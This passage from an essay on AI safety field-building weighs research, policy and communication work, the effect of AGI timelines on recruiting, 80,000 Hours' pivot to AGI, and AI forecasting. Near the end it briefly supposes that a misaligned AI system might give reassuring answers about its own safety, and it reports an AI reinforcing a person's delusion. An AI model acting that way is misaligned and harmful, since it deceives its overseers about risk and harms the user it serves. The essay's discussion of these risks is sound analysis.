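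The main options for donors and staff who would rather fund or do the work themselves than teach are research, policy and public communication. Research can produce results without anyone first having to change career. But a donor who funds another junior researcher may face the same shortage of supervisors, and AI systems increasingly do the routine parts of the work. The organisations Teichman spoke to expect to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years.

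Policy may have more room for new people. Żurek guesses that fellowships produce a few hundred people a year for policy work, far fewer than for technical research, and that the people most needed are experienced political operators and those who understand both the technology and government. GovAI, which does research and trains people for this work, says that in 2025 alumni of its programmes went on to places such as the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. The work often requires living in Washington or Brussels, and sometimes a particular citizenship or a security clearance, so most CFAR instructors couldn't simply switch to it. Żurek is less sure about policy than about any other part of the field, because so little has been published on what employers there need.

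Public communication suits former teachers of rationality better, since they have spent years explaining difficult ideas to strangers. MIRI has already moved towards this work. If governments won't act until voters care, it could do more good than another hundred researchers, but a persuasive mistake would also spread further than under the other options.

Donors can redirect money much more easily than people can change jobs. A donor can quickly switch from funding CFAR to funding a policy fellowship, but an instructor who has taught for ten years can't move into other work as quickly. CFAR's present instructors also work for it only a few hours at a time, so their teaching takes little away from the field. Nor does AI safety lose money when a donation to CFAR comes from someone who cares about clear thinking and would otherwise have given to an unrelated cause, such as an orchestra.

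### How many years are left?

Recruiting pays off later than direct work, so its value depends on how long remains before AI becomes powerful enough to determine the outcome. If five years remain, a recruit who needs three years to become useful does two years of useful work. If fifteen remain, the same recruit does twelve and is six times as valuable, although the time available has only tripled.

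The staff could instead spend their time on research. Suppose four years of teaching produce one recruit. With five years left, a year of teaching yields half a year of useful work (0.25 × 2), less than the full year the teacher could have done directly. With fifteen years left, it yields three years (0.25 × 12). Teaching and research yield the same amount when seven years are left.

Nobody knows how many years remain, so it would be a mistake to plan as if the best guess were certain. If five and fifteen years are equally likely, teaching yields 1.75 years of work on average and still beats direct work. A year of work may well be worth more if time is short, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. But on these numbers, a year of work in the five-year case would have to be worth more than four times as much as one in the fifteen-year case before direct work came out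 ahead.

The delay also varies widely with the kind of teaching. A summer programme for gifted school students might take ten years to produce a researcher, so it would be almost useless if only five years remained before advanced AI arrived. A workshop for people who already run AI safety organisations could help the following week. Short timelines therefore count heavily against recruiting young people, but hardly at all against improving the judgment of people who already make important decisions.

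Field builders who expect fast AI progress have mostly responded by recruiting faster. MATS is going from two cohorts a year to three. BlueDot now starts its courses every month and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. They may be right that a twelve-week fellowship is quick enough, but people who run training programmes are also unlikely to conclude that it is too late for training.

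### 80,000 Hours bets on AI

80,000 Hours, which had advised people on careers in many causes, made the clearest change of plan. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. It now thought that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that there was a brief chance to influence it before laws and habits were fixed.

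It sensibly weighed the opportunity cost of each activity separately. Its older articles would stay online, but it would publish almost nothing new that had no bearing on AI, because writing about other subjects took time away from writing about AI. Its job board would keep listing jobs outside AI, with a higher bar, because listing them took little time away from finding jobs in AI.

Many readers were unhappy. One, who works on AI full-time, cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on the cause they cared about most. For most of them, that cause isn't existential risk. Staff at 80,000 Hours (2025) accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped to reach new audiences, such as older people who respond to urgency. They also thought that careers differ so much in value that a smaller audience could still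 do more good.

A student organiser at the University of Chicago said that their group would probably stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice, since they hadn't yet chosen a cause. Another commenter said that sending them there was like a bait and switch. Someone replied that it was better for 80,000 Hours to be open about where its advice led than to look neutral when it wasn't. CFAR's supporters had the same argument in 2016, and openness seems the better policy here too. But if student groups stop referring people, 80,000 Hours will lose some who would have been persuaded to prioritise AI in a year or two.

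Other critics wanted to leave the existing organisation as it was and set up a separate one for AI, partly to protect the original's reputation in case AI progress stalled. Staff said this would take time they didn't have, and that they needed to use the existing website, which people already trusted, to tell readers how urgent AI was. AI progress hasn't stalled so far, so the worry about reputation looks weaker than it did.

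In early 2026, however, 80,000 Hours changed its AGI forecast from "by 2030" to "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than an even chance. This matters for recruitment because someone who starts retraining at the end of 2026 and needs three years would have one useful year before the end of 2030, but six before the end of 2035.

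The forum user untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours promise in advance to return to its old approach if, for example, AI investment fell below a certain sum or models failed a certain test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said only that it would work out what signs should make it reconsider. A specific promise would be better, because people who have reorganised their whole staff around a forecast will find it hard to notice that it was wrong. *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* criticises 80,000 Hours for not consulting anyone publicly beforehand. Consultation might have produced such a promise at the start and given other organisations time to take over the work 80,000 Hours was dropping.

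### Can AI do the thinking instead?

Forecasting is the part of rationality that researchers have been best able to measure, and AI systems have become very good at it. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Metaculus also compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, which amounts to a tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points a question.

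Someone who wants a better forecast of an election can now ask an AI system instead of taking a course like the Good Judgment Project's. A donor to the new CFAR finds that these systems are also good at rough numerical estimates and at planning backwards from a deadline. The donor notes that people are testing them as mediators in disagreements too, which is much of what double crux is for. But in some of the donor's own sessions, the AI only reinforced a delusion.

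So people still have to judge which questions to ask and which answers to trust. Teichman's interviews contain some evidence that this takes skill. Senior engineers notice when an AI system has designed a program badly and tell it what to fix, while juniors tend to accept the design and build on it until someone has to rewrite the whole program. But the senior engineers learned this by writing a lot of software, rather than by studying reasoning in general. This suggests that people will check an AI's work best in subjects they know well, and that a general workshop would help less than its teachers might hope.

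The Metaculus results also cover questions that can be settled within months, so an AI system's record on them is no better a guide to the chance of human extinction than the superforecasters' record was. When the question is whether a new AI system is safe, a system that had picked up the wrong goals might also have reasons to give a reassuring answer, and so might the company selling it.

Easily available forecasts won't help people who don't want to hear them. An AI system could have given Kahneman's textbook team a discouraging forecast sooner, but the team would still have had to decide to stop.
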